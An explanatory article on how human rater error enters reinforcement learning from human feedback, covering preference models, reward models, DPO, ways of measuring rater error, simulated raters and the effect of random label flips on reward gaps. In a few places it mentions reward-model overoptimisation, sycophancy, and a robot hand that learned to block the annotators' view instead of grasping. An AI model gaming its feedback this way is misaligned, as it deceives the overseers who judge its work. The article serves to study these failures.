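# Human error in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and whether AI assistance for raters can offset it

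## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores the system's actions so that it can learn to score higher. For many tasks nobody can write that formula, but people can pick the better of two summaries, or of two attempts by a robot to do a backflip. RLHF turns these choices into a score that a computer can maximise. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and video games, and it became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one part of a longer training process today, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. It is mainly used for qualities that are hard to quantify, such as style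 and tone.

The method depends on raters, the people whose judgements serve as training data. Raters work quickly, get tired, miss things and disagree with one another. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which human evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with unlimited time. One response is AI assistance, in which an AI gives raters a critique, some evidence or a verdict before they choose. This can correct some mistakes and introduce others.

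### One preference label, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a company's annual report. The policy (the system being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses) produces two summaries. Output A gives the right profit figure, while output B reads more smoothly but gives last year's figure. A rater compares them and picks A. The record of that choice is called a preference label.

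*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process at full scale. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts to teach GPT-3 the basic format. The contractors then ranked the system's own outputs for about 33,000 prompts. Raters preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

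To get from choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Every output has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers A depends only on the reward gap, the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%. A gap of 2.2 gives 1 / (1 + 0.11), so raters choose A about 90% of the time. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, and the unit of the gap depends on how noisy the raters are. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) makes this dependence on noise explicit by dividing the gap by a noise scale. Doubling that scale in the example would lower the 90% to 75%.

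Developers then fit a reward model, usually a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. For each label, training reduces the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores A 2.2 above B. A label for A has a loss of about 0.1 and pushes the gap up a little. A label for B has a loss of about 2.3 and pulls the gap down nine times as hard. If nine raters in ten choose A, the nine small increases and the one large decrease cancel out, and the gap stays at 2.2. So the formula allows for some raters choosing the worse output. Contrary labels cause problems when they are more common than the gap implies, or when they follow a pattern.

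The last stage usually involves no new human judgement. The policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, without human labels. Unless developers collect new comparisons, any errors the reward model learned from its raters pass into the policy without further human review.

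### The penalty for leaving the starting policy

Developers rarely let the policy pursue the score without limit. In the standard objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, training maximises

average reward-model score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the new policy favours responses that the starting policy rarely gave. The weight β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of output it was fitted on, and an unrestrained policy tends to collapse into a handful of high-scoring answers.

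The objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. If the starting policy gives A and B equally often, a reward gap of 2.2 with β = 1 makes A nine times as likely as B. With β = 0.5, A is about 81 times as likely. A smaller β amplifies any gap in the reward model's scores, whether or not the gap is right, so 1/β can serve as a measure of optimisation pressure. Aouad and colleagues cap the divergence where others penalise it, but the trade-off is the same.

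How much the penalty helps is less clear. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that it worked much like stopping training early and brought no measurable gain in true quality at a given distance from the starting policy. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

### Best-of-N and direct preference optimisation

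Best-of-N uses the reward model without further training of the policy. The system samples N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Increasing N adds optimisation pressure, but slowly. The divergence from the starting policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and only 10 for N = 60,000, the largest value that Gao and colleagues tried. Reinforcement learning diverges far more than best-of-N for a similar effect, so this figure can't be used to compare the two methods.

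Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the training and drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution above and solved it for the reward. The score of a response then equals β times the logarithm of its new probability over its starting probability, plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. In a comparison of two responses this common term cancels. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss on the policy itself:

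DPO loss = −log σ( β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)] )

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting policy, A is the output the rater chose and B is the one the rater rejected. Each training step raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, and the step is largest when the policy's implied scores favour B. This is efficient when the rater is right, but when the rater accidentally mislabels an easy pair, the wrong label moves the policy more than the correct one would have. DPO makes the same assumption about raters and uses the same β as the longer pipeline, but it gives developers no separate reward model to examine for errors before the policy changes.

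### Feedback on robots and games

In robotics and games, people judge behaviour rather than text. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games. The contractors took three to five seconds per pair. They could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers discarded the pairs that contractors could not compare. The researchers scored each clip by summing its predicted rewards, then applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the scores. On the robot tasks, training with 700 human labels nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the real reward function.

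The researchers collected new labels as the agent improved. When they instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

Other systems learn from approval given while the agent acts. In TAMER, an early method that Lambert describes, a person scores the agent's actions and a reward model learns from the scores. COACH, a related method, treats positive and negative feedback as an estimate of how much better or worse an action was than the agent's usual behaviour, and uses that estimate to adjust the policy.

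### What counts as an error

A label is wrong when it contradicts the true reward, which is the score an output deserves by the standard the feedback is meant to express. The error rate, ε, is the share of labels that are wrong. With real raters, nobody observes the true reward, so experimenters use substitutes. Christiano and colleagues used the task's own reward function to generate error-free labels for comparison. Gao and colleagues treated a large "gold" reward model as the truth, used it to label 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. Other studies settle for expert labels.

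A stand-in can also be a poor standard. Christiano's team asked raters on one robot task, the Ant, to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The human labels then produced better results than the error-free labels, as measured by the task's own reward function.

If seven of ten raters choose A and three choose B, the Bradley-Terry formula converts this split into a gap of about 0.85, regardless of what caused the split. There are at least three possible causes.

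The three raters may have made a mistake. They did not check the profit figure, and they would change their answer on a second look. The true gap is larger than 0.85, and more careful checking would recover it.

Raters who disagree with the majority may also have judged correctly by a different standard. If two summaries are accurate but one is short and the other thorough, a manager in a hurry and an investor can reasonably disagree about which is better. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a true reward might not exist where the judgement is subjective, as with aesthetic criteria. "Correcting" the minority would then remove a preference without reducing the number of errors, so an error rate is meaningful only once someone has decided whose standard counts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their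 procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers, and that more work is needed on how it performs where people disagree.

The pair may also be a near-tie. At a gap of 0.2, the formula predicts that 45% of raters will pick the slightly worse output. Those labels contradict the true reward and count towards ε, but a policy that follows them loses very little reward. A high error rate on near-ties is therefore much less worrying than the same rate on pairs where one output is clearly better. Letting raters declare a tie, as Christiano's team did, removes part of the problem.

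The formula has the opposite weakness on easy pairs, where it implies that the error rate approaches zero as the gap widens, falling below 1% at a gap of 5. Christiano and colleagues found this implausible because people make mistakes even on obvious cases. They assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, however clear the pair is. Random answers are wrong half the time, so under this assumption the error rate never falls below 5%.

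It is seldom clear from real labels which of these causes was at work. On most of the Atari games, training on human labels worked about as well as training on the same number of error-free labels, or slightly worse, and often only as well as training on 40% fewer error-free labels. The researchers suggested that labelling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors or the uneven pace of labelling might explain this, but did not separate their effects.

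### Random and systematic error

The effect of rater mistakes depends heavily on whether they follow a pattern. Random errors are label flips unrelated to what the outputs contain. For example, a contractor who loses concentration may click the wrong button regardless of which summary is longer or more polite. With enough labels, random errors largely average out.

Systematic errors favour some recognisable feature of the outputs. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which annotators judged from flat images whether a robotic hand was grasping an object in a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the annotators' viewpoint and the object instead of grasping it, because the annotators could not tell the difference. Adding more annotators would not have helped, since they could all have made the same mistake from the same images. In language models, the favoured feature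 may be length, confidence or agreement with the user's opinions (sycophancy).

Whether a rating error is random or systematic depends partly on who the raters are. One person's fondness for bullet points is systematic within that person's labels. Across a hundred raters, it may average out if their habits differ, but it will persist if most of them share it.

Most methods for learning from feedback assume that people are noisy but unbiased, which Lindner and El-Assady (2022) call simply wrong in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*. The assumption persists because it keeps the learning problem tractable. Developers also tend not to know what biases their raters have. The experiments in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference learning in control tasks, likewise give the learning algorithm no information about the type or degree of its simulated raters' bias.

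Anyone who collects preference labels therefore needs to know how much error, and of which kind, training can tolerate before the policy gets worse by the true reward. The reward model's own score does not show when this happens, since Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rose and then fell as they optimised harder against a fitted model. Label collectors also need to know whether AI assistance can reduce the error without adding a systematic error of its own.

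## Measuring rater error and simulating it

Developers who collect real preference labels can't look up the true reward, so they estimate the error rate indirectly. They can compare the labels with an expert's, compare raters with each other, ask the same rater twice, or plant test items with a known answer. These methods can give very different figures for the same raters, because each detects different kinds of error.

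### Checking labels against an expert's

The most direct way to measure rater error is to have an expert label a random sample of pairs and count how often the raters chose differently. The sample has to be fairly large. If raters are wrong on 20% of pairs, a sample of 400 will give an estimate within about four percentage points of the true rate 95% of the time.

Experts also make mistakes, and these inflate the estimate of rater error if they are independent of the raters' mistakes. Suppose an expert is wrong on 10% of pairs and a rater on 20%. They choose differently when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of pairs. If both choose the same fluent but false summary, however, they agree, and the estimate leaves out the rater's mistake.

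*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects error rates from earlier work. It lists rates of 19 to 37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a benchmark of questions for chatbots, 15% to about 41% for AI labellers, depending on the dataset, and 21 to 37% for reward models. The earlier papers date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current AI labellers.

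Gao, Alon and Metzler call a label noisy when it contradicts a ground truth, such as an expert's preference. But they took the crowd-worker range from another paper and do not specify whether that paper compared the workers with experts or with each other. This matters because two raters can disagree on 37% of pairs even if each is wrong on far fewer.

### Comparing raters with each other

Suppose two raters have the same error rate ε and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

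agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

and, for raters who do better than chance,

ε = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If two raters make mistakes independently and at the same rate, 63% agreement implies that each has an error rate of (1 − √0.26) / 2, or about 24.5%. If one rater is always right, every disagreement is the other's mistake, so the other's error rate is 37%.

Either reading could apply to HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preference labels on chatbot conversations. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites agreement of about 63% between researchers and the dataset's annotators. The annotators' error rate would be 37% if the researchers were always right, and 24.5% if the researchers erred as often as the annotators. Wu infers noise of 10 to 15% from this figure, but two raters with error rates in that range would agree on 74.5 to 82% of pairs. If the MT-Bench range above describes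 disagreement between workers, their error rates would be about 11 to 24.5%.

The formula underestimates the error rate when some pairs are harder than others. Suppose two raters are always right on half the pairs and guess on the other half. Each is wrong 25% of the time. They agree on all of the easy pairs and half of the hard ones, or 75% in total, and for that level of agreement the formula gives an error rate of only 15%.

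Shared mistakes distort the result much more. If 20% of pairs contain a fluent but false summary that always fools both raters, and each rater independently errs on 10% of the remaining pairs, the true error rate is 20% + 8% = 28%. The raters agree on all of the deceptive pairs and 82% of the others, or 85.6% overall, so the formula gives an error rate of only about 8%. High agreement therefore suggests that random error is low, but it doesn't rule out systematic error.

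### Experts who apply different standards

Disagreement can also make error look more common than it is, because raters may be applying different standards. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this with three certified psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. The researchers wrote prompts from imaginary users with mental-health problems and had four language models answer them. After a 90-minute session on using the rating scales consistently, the psychiatrists independently rated all 360 responses on eight qualities, from empathy to severity of potential harm.

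Agreement was poor on every quality. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the common minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists differed most on responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least on those about ADHD.

The low scores came at least partly from a strict standard, not just from carelessness. One psychiatrist rated 332 of the 360 responses 2 out of 5 on whether they made the limits of an AI system clear, and almost always gave a 2 when a colleague gave a 4. In an interview, this psychiatrist explained that a response earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional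 help.

These results don't translate directly to preference labels. A strict rater and a lenient one can give every response a different score and still prefer the same response in every pair, so part of the disagreement would disappear if raters compared responses instead of scoring them. The study also had only three raters, but it does show that raters with expert credentials don't necessarily apply the same standard.

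### Asking the same rater twice

Asking a rater the same question twice isolates the rater's own inconsistency from differences between raters' standards. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers asked people which of two AI responses they would prefer to receive. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices first marked "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on those marked "much better".

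If each answer is an independent attempt to report one stable preference, the agreement formula gives an error rate of 20% for 68% agreement. With so few comparisons, the error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 31%. The calculation also ignores the "about the same" option, which gave participants another way to change their answer.

Asking a rater the same question twice misses any mistake the rater makes consistently, such as always picking the longer answer. Reversing the order of the two responses the second time at least exposes raters who favour whichever response is on the left. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this check in a study where annotators rated how similar two responses were. Individual annotators were highly stable, but they agreed with each other much less about similarity of meaning. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement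 measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.33 for meaning and 0.61 for form. Stable individuals who disagree probably have different standards or different habits, and repeated questions don't show which.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for accidental repeats in two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and some scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 20% of 683 such cases, the person's scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator saw an identical exchange of greetings three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers regard this as a "non-attitude", an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to enter a number.

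In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. It reports inconsistent ratings in 36% of 673 cases, but this figure includes four pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to differ in harm. On the three pairs they considered equivalent in meaning, a person's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to one wording of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor and 0 to another.

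Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points higher than the other half did, so filtering moved the verdicts towards "harmful". Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not symmetric noise around a common average.

That conclusion may partly reflect the scale. Raters who score nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, and random errors around a true score of 95 can go much further down than up. The inconsistent raters could therefore have lower averages without being more permissive about harm. The experiment also doesn't show which judgments were right. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model. They also note that consistency checks can't detect raters who steadily interpret "helpful"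 in a way the developer did not intend.

### Planting test items

A developer can also mix in items with a known answer. In the study of similarity ratings, some pairs were two identical responses, and in the second round annotators gave these pairs the expected top score in 15 of 16 judgments. For preference labels, a developer could do the same by inserting a false figure into one of two identical summaries.

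Planted items measure error directly, but only on items like the planted ones. Comparisons between identical responses mainly detect raters who aren't reading. A rater can pass all of these checks and still miss a subtle factual mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. Harder test items are more informative, but they cost about as much as expert labels because someone has to establish the right answers first.

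Developers can combine the methods at modest cost. A few hundred expert-checked pairs give an overall error rate, and showing raters a small share of pairs again with the two responses in reverse order indicates how much of that error is inconsistency. If raters disagree with the experts far more often than with themselves, the likely cause is a stable habit or a different standard, and asking them again won't help.

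### What raters notice about their own choices

Wu ran an experiment on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for the alternative. Fifty online participants each judged 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, a new page displayed the chosen response and asked for a justification. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead displayed the rejected response, under a heading that labeled it as the participant's choice.

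Participants objected on 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four of their swaps. In 21% of cases, participants defended the rejected response by citing details that appeared only in that response. One praised the accuracy of an answer that described Lucifer as a planet.

The 91% doesn't measure how often preference labels are wrong. Participants chose between the two responses with both in view, before the swap, and an ordinary labelling system would have recorded that choice. The experiment doesn't show whether the choice was right or whether the same person would have made it again. The swap was also hard to spot because the page displayed only one response, without its original label. In 34.5% of cases the justification matched the response the participant had originally chosen, so some people evidently remembered their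 reasons without noticing or mentioning the swap.

The result weakens two common safeguards. A written justification is poor evidence that the rater had good reasons when choosing, since people can write an equally fluent one for the opposite choice. A confirmation page that shows only the selected response is unlikely to catch a misclick. Wu reports that participants' first choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels on 56.1% of pairs, not much better than chance. This comparison can't separate the participants' mistakes from those already in the dataset.

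### Simulated raters for robots and games

Simulation avoids the problem of not knowing the true reward, because the experimenter chooses the reward function. A program labels pairs according to that function, and the experimenter adds errors of a chosen kind at a chosen rate. The experimenter can then trace any damage to the policy to those errors.

The simulated raters in *B-Pref*, which the benchmark calls teachers, compare clips of a simulated robot. For each pair, the program follows four steps:

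1. If even the better clip earns less total reward than a "skip" threshold, discard the pair.
2. If the two totals differ by less than an "equal" threshold, record a tie.
3. Otherwise, choose a clip using the Bradley-Terry formula, with each reward gap multiplied by a rationality constant k.
4. Flip the choice with probability ε.

The constant k appears as β in the benchmark, but it is unrelated to the penalty weight β in RLHF. At k = 0 the teacher picks either clip with equal probability, and as k grows it approaches perfect accuracy. Another parameter, γ, controls how much the teacher remembers by multiplying each step's reward by γ once for every step that remains in the clip. With γ = 0.9, a reward 22 steps before the end counts for about a tenth of its value.

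| Teacher | Behaviour | Departure from the perfect teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward | None (k → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0) |
| Noisily rational | Errs mostly on close pairs | k = 1 |
| Mistaken | Errs equally often on all pairs | ε = 0.1 |
| Short-sighted | Gives most weight to the end of the clip | γ = 0.9 |
| Skipping | Discards pairs in which both clips are poor | Skip threshold above 0 |
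| Undecided | Calls close pairs a tie | Equal threshold above 0 |

The *B-Pref* experiments change one setting at a time to isolate each effect. Only the noisily rational, mistaken and short-sighted teachers give wrong labels. The skipping teacher gives fewer labels, and the undecided teacher gives weaker ones.

A single pair of clips shows how much the kind of error matters. Suppose each clip shows a robot for 20 steps. In clip A, the robot walks well for the first 15 steps, earning a reward of 0.4 at each, and then falls and earns nothing. In clip B, it lies on the ground for 15 steps, earning nothing, and then gets up and earns 0.8 at each of the last five. Clip A is better, with a total reward of 6 compared with 4 for clip B.

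- **The mistaken teacher** picks B 10% of the time.
- **The noisily rational teacher** sees a gap of 2 and picks B with probability 1 / (1 + e²), or about 12%.
- **The short-sighted teacher** values A at only 1.9 and B at 3.3, so it picks B every time.

If ten simulated raters of each type voted on this pair, the mistaken and noisily rational groups would very probably choose A. The short-sighted group would choose B unanimously, giving it an agreement rate of 100% and an error rate of 100%.

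### Simulated raters for text

Gao, Alon and Metzler argue that some of these teachers don't suit language models, because people don't usually judge a text by its last few words and labelling tasks for text often don't allow ties. Their experiments instead use three simulated labellers, all based on a gold reward model that supplies the true scores.

The random labeller reverses the correct preference at a fixed rate, like the mistaken teacher. The stochastic labeller uses the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap between the two outputs' scores divided by a temperature, so a higher temperature means more mistakes. The Gaussian labeller adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation δ to each output's score, then picks the output with the higher noisy score. The noise in the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × δ. This labeller is meant to represent a reward model that has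 learned people's preferences imperfectly.

The summaries of the annual report from the previous section had a reward gap of 2.2. The table below gives the chance that each labeller picks the summary with the wrong profit figure, along with results for a near-tie and a very easy pair. The settings are a 20% flip rate, a temperature of 1 and a δ of 1.2.

| Reward gap | Random | Stochastic | Gaussian |
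|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 20% | 45% | 45% |
| 2.2 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

With these settings, the stochastic and Gaussian labellers are almost interchangeable on any one pair. They would differ if the same output appeared in several pairs and kept its noisy score. The Gaussian labeller would then repeat the same scoring error in every pair, while the stochastic labeller would make a fresh draw for each one. Gao, Alon and Metzler sampled eight outputs per prompt and grouped them into four pairs, so each output appeared only once and this difference could not affect their results.

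To compare the labellers fairly, the researchers set them to the same average error rate. On 1,000 examples from each dataset, they raised each labeller's noise in small steps until its error rate reached the target. For a 20% rate, the stochastic labeller needed a temperature of 0.9 on Reddit summaries but only 0.53 on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, because the score gaps were smaller in the dialogues. The same temperature can therefore produce very different error rates on different datasets.

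An average error rate also doesn't show which pairs raters get wrong. A random labeller with a 20% error rate makes many serious mistakes on easy pairs, while a stochastic labeller with the same rate makes most of its mistakes on near-ties. To estimate which is closer to real raters, developers can sort expert-checked pairs by how clearly the expert preferred one output and see whether the raters' error rate falls as the choice gets easier.

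### Errors that depend on what the clips contain

Real mistakes may also depend on visible features of the outputs. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulate this by giving each pair its own flip probability, N. If a perfect rater would choose clip A with probability p, the simulated rater chooses it with probability

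p × (1 − N) + (1 − p) × N

With p = 0.9 and N = 0.2, this comes to 74%. If N is the same for every pair, the result is ordinary random error. Li and colleagues make N depend on the pair in several ways:

- **Similarity.** Raters confuse clips that look alike. One version sets N to 1/d², capped at 1, where d is the distance between the clips. At a distance of 5 the rater errs 4% of the time, and at a distance of 2, 25% of the time.
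- **Magnitude.** Raters misjudge clips in which some feature is extreme, such as the force in a robot's joints, because the movement looks unstable.
- **Uncertainty.** Raters err on the pairs that the current reward model finds hardest, meaning those with the closest predicted rewards.
- **Hybrid.** A weighted score combines the reward model's uncertainty with similarity or magnitude, and the program flips labels on the pairs that score highest.

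Some of these rules produce more errors than human confusion would. People who can't tell two clips apart will guess, and half of their guesses will be right. In the similarity formula, N reaches 1 when the clips are at a distance of 1 or less, so the simulated rater is wrong every time. The uncertainty rule likewise flips every label below a threshold. A rater who is reliably wrong on hard pairs does more damage than one who guesses, so a simulation of ordinary confusion should cap N at 0.5.

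Feature-dependent error is a broader category than systematic error, because flips can cluster on similar clips without favouring any particular behaviour. The magnitude rule can introduce such a preference. With the scaling constant set to 1, the published formula turns a difference of 3 in average joint force into a flip probability of 80% if the more forceful clip comes first and 20% if it comes second. This contradicts the researchers' assumption that the order of the clips doesn't matter. Anyone who reuses the formula should check whether the resulting labels favour forceful clips, gentle clips or a position on the screen.

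Li and colleagues also measured the mistakes of AI raters. They used three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes images as well as text, to judge pairs of images from two tasks. In the first task, balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest model was wrong on 46% of pairs and the largest on 0.8%. In the second, pushing a ball into a goal with a robot arm, the rates were 46% and 30%. Many of the mistakes involved images that looked alike, which supports the similarity rule for these AI raters. The researchers suggest that people err in the same way, but they leave user studies to future work.

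### Do simulated raters resemble people?

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared human labels with those of a perfect simulated rater. The researchers trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk or run. For each task, they trained one policy on human labels and one on simulated labels, with ten rounds of 100 labelled pairs. Fifty people judged every pair in the human condition, and the majority answer became the label. Participants could also declare a tie or say they could not tell.

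In the first round, the human and simulated raters judged the same clips. Their labels matched on 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and 58% for running. The mismatches aren't necessarily human errors, because the simulated rater never declared a tie, so every human tie counted as a mismatch. Carelessness can't explain many of them, because if each of 50 people independently made a mistake 25% of the time, the majority would almost never be wrong. The remaining mismatches must come mostly from near-ties or from ways of judging that many participants shared.

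The human labels were also more useful at this stage, despite the mismatches. The researchers scored each policy by dividing its reward by that of a policy trained on the task's real reward function. After one round, the policies trained on human labels scored 0.87 for walking, against 0.69 with simulated labels, and they scored slightly higher on the other two tasks. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that ties helped by keeping the reward model from learning strong preferences between clips that were about equally bad.

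Over the full training run, the pattern reversed. The human and simulated conditions performed about equally well until the last round of labels. After that, the policies trained on human labels fell behind:

| Task | Human labels | Simulated labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stand | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The researchers' explanation is that people find it harder to guide a policy once its behaviour is close to the target. Yet agreement between participants rose during training, from barely above chance to a moderate level, which would be surprising if they were guessing more. Both findings would fit if participants shared a standard that differed from the task's reward function. This may well have happened, since the policy that learned to "walk" from human labels in fact ran, with both feet off the ground at times.

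High agreement also did not reliably indicate useful labels within a single round. The walking policy scored 0.56 when trained on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, compared with 0.87 for a random selection and 0.49 for the pairs with the least agreement. The order was the same for standing, but for running, the high-agreement pairs did slightly better than the random ones.

On these three tasks, a perfect simulated rater was a reasonable substitute for a crowd during early development, but it overstated how well the final policy would perform. A single rater per pair is cheaper and more common than a panel of 50, but would probably have done worse. Metcalf and colleagues did not test any of the error-prone simulated raters, so their results don't show whether a 10% flip rate or a short-sighted teacher would have come closer to the human outcome.

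## What random error does to the reward model

The simplest simulated rater flips each label with the same probability, regardless of what the outputs contain. Simple algebra shows how these flips affect a reward model trained on plenty of labels. Experiments on real datasets broadly match the algebra, but researchers disagree about whether the results show that reward models are robust or fragile.

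### How flips shrink reward gaps

Suppose an attentive rater would choose output A over output B with probability p, and an accident such as a misclick then reverses the label with probability ε. The label favours A if the rater chose A and no accident happened, or if the rater chose B and an accident reversed it:

observed share for A = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Here ε counts only the accidents, and not the contrary choices that the Bradley-Terry formula already allows for. Subtracting ½ from both sides makes the effect easier to see:

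observed share − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Random flips shrink every preference's distance from an even split by the same factor. When a quarter of labels are flipped (ε = 0.25), that distance halves, so a 90% preference appears in the labels as 70%. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, express the same relationship by giving each label a reliability weight of 1 − ε. A label with a weight of 1 is fully reliable, one at ½ carries no information, and one below ½ is more useful reversed.

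As long as ε is below 0.5, the better output still gets more than half of the labels, so the ranking stays the same, but the reward gaps shrink. The two summaries of the annual report had a gap of 2.2. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the gap that fits the labels is log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. However much better A is, B still gets at least a share ε of the labels, so the fitted gap can't exceed log((1 − ε)/ε).

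| True gap | Fitted gap, ε = 0.1 | Fitted gap, ε = 0.25 | Fitted gap, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 2.2 | 1.52 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Upper limit | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.41 |

Small reward gaps keep about 1 − 2ε of their size, and large ones keep less. At ε = 0.25, a gap of 0.2 keeps half its size, and a gap of 5 keeps only about a fifth. As a result, the reward model's penalty for a response that almost no careful rater would choose is only slightly larger than its penalty for a summary with the wrong profit figure.

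The upper limit applies to a pair considered on its own. A reward model gives each output a single score, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Suppose A beats B by 2.2 and B beats C by 2.2. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the labels imply a gap of 0.85 for each of these pairs, which add up to 1.70, but a gap of only 1.07 between A and C. No set of scores fits these labels exactly. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit has gaps of 0.65, 0.65 and 1.30, which still ranks the outputs correctly.

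Raters who are less sensitive to quality do less damage than raters who flip labels at random. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates them with a temperature, like the stochastic labeller above. Doubling the temperature halves every gap, so a gap of 5 becomes 2.5, compared with 1.08 when a quarter of the labels are flipped. Because the gaps stay in proportion, a developer could cancel the change by halving the penalty weight β. Flipped labels shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones, which no choice of β can correct.

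### How many more labels the same preference needs

Flips also make weak preferences harder to detect. With n labels, the observed share for A varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n). For a preference to stand out from an even split by z standard deviations, the number of labels has to be about

n = z² / (4 × (1 − 2ε)² × (p − ½)²)

For a near-tie with p = 0.55 and z = 2, 400 labels are enough if none are flipped. The requirement rises to 625 labels at a flip rate of 10%, 1,600 at 25% and 10,000 at 40%. A flip rate of ε multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)², which grows without limit as ε approaches 0.5.

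These labels can come from different pairs. A reward model can use thousands of prompts with one label each to learn that raters prefer correct figures, so a large dataset can make up for many flipped labels. But extra labels only restore the ranking. The shrinkage in the table would remain even with unlimited labels of the same kind.

Flips added in an experiment also come on top of errors already in the dataset. If the two are independent, their factors multiply:

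1 − 2ε(total) = (1 − 2ε(existing)) × (1 − 2ε(added))

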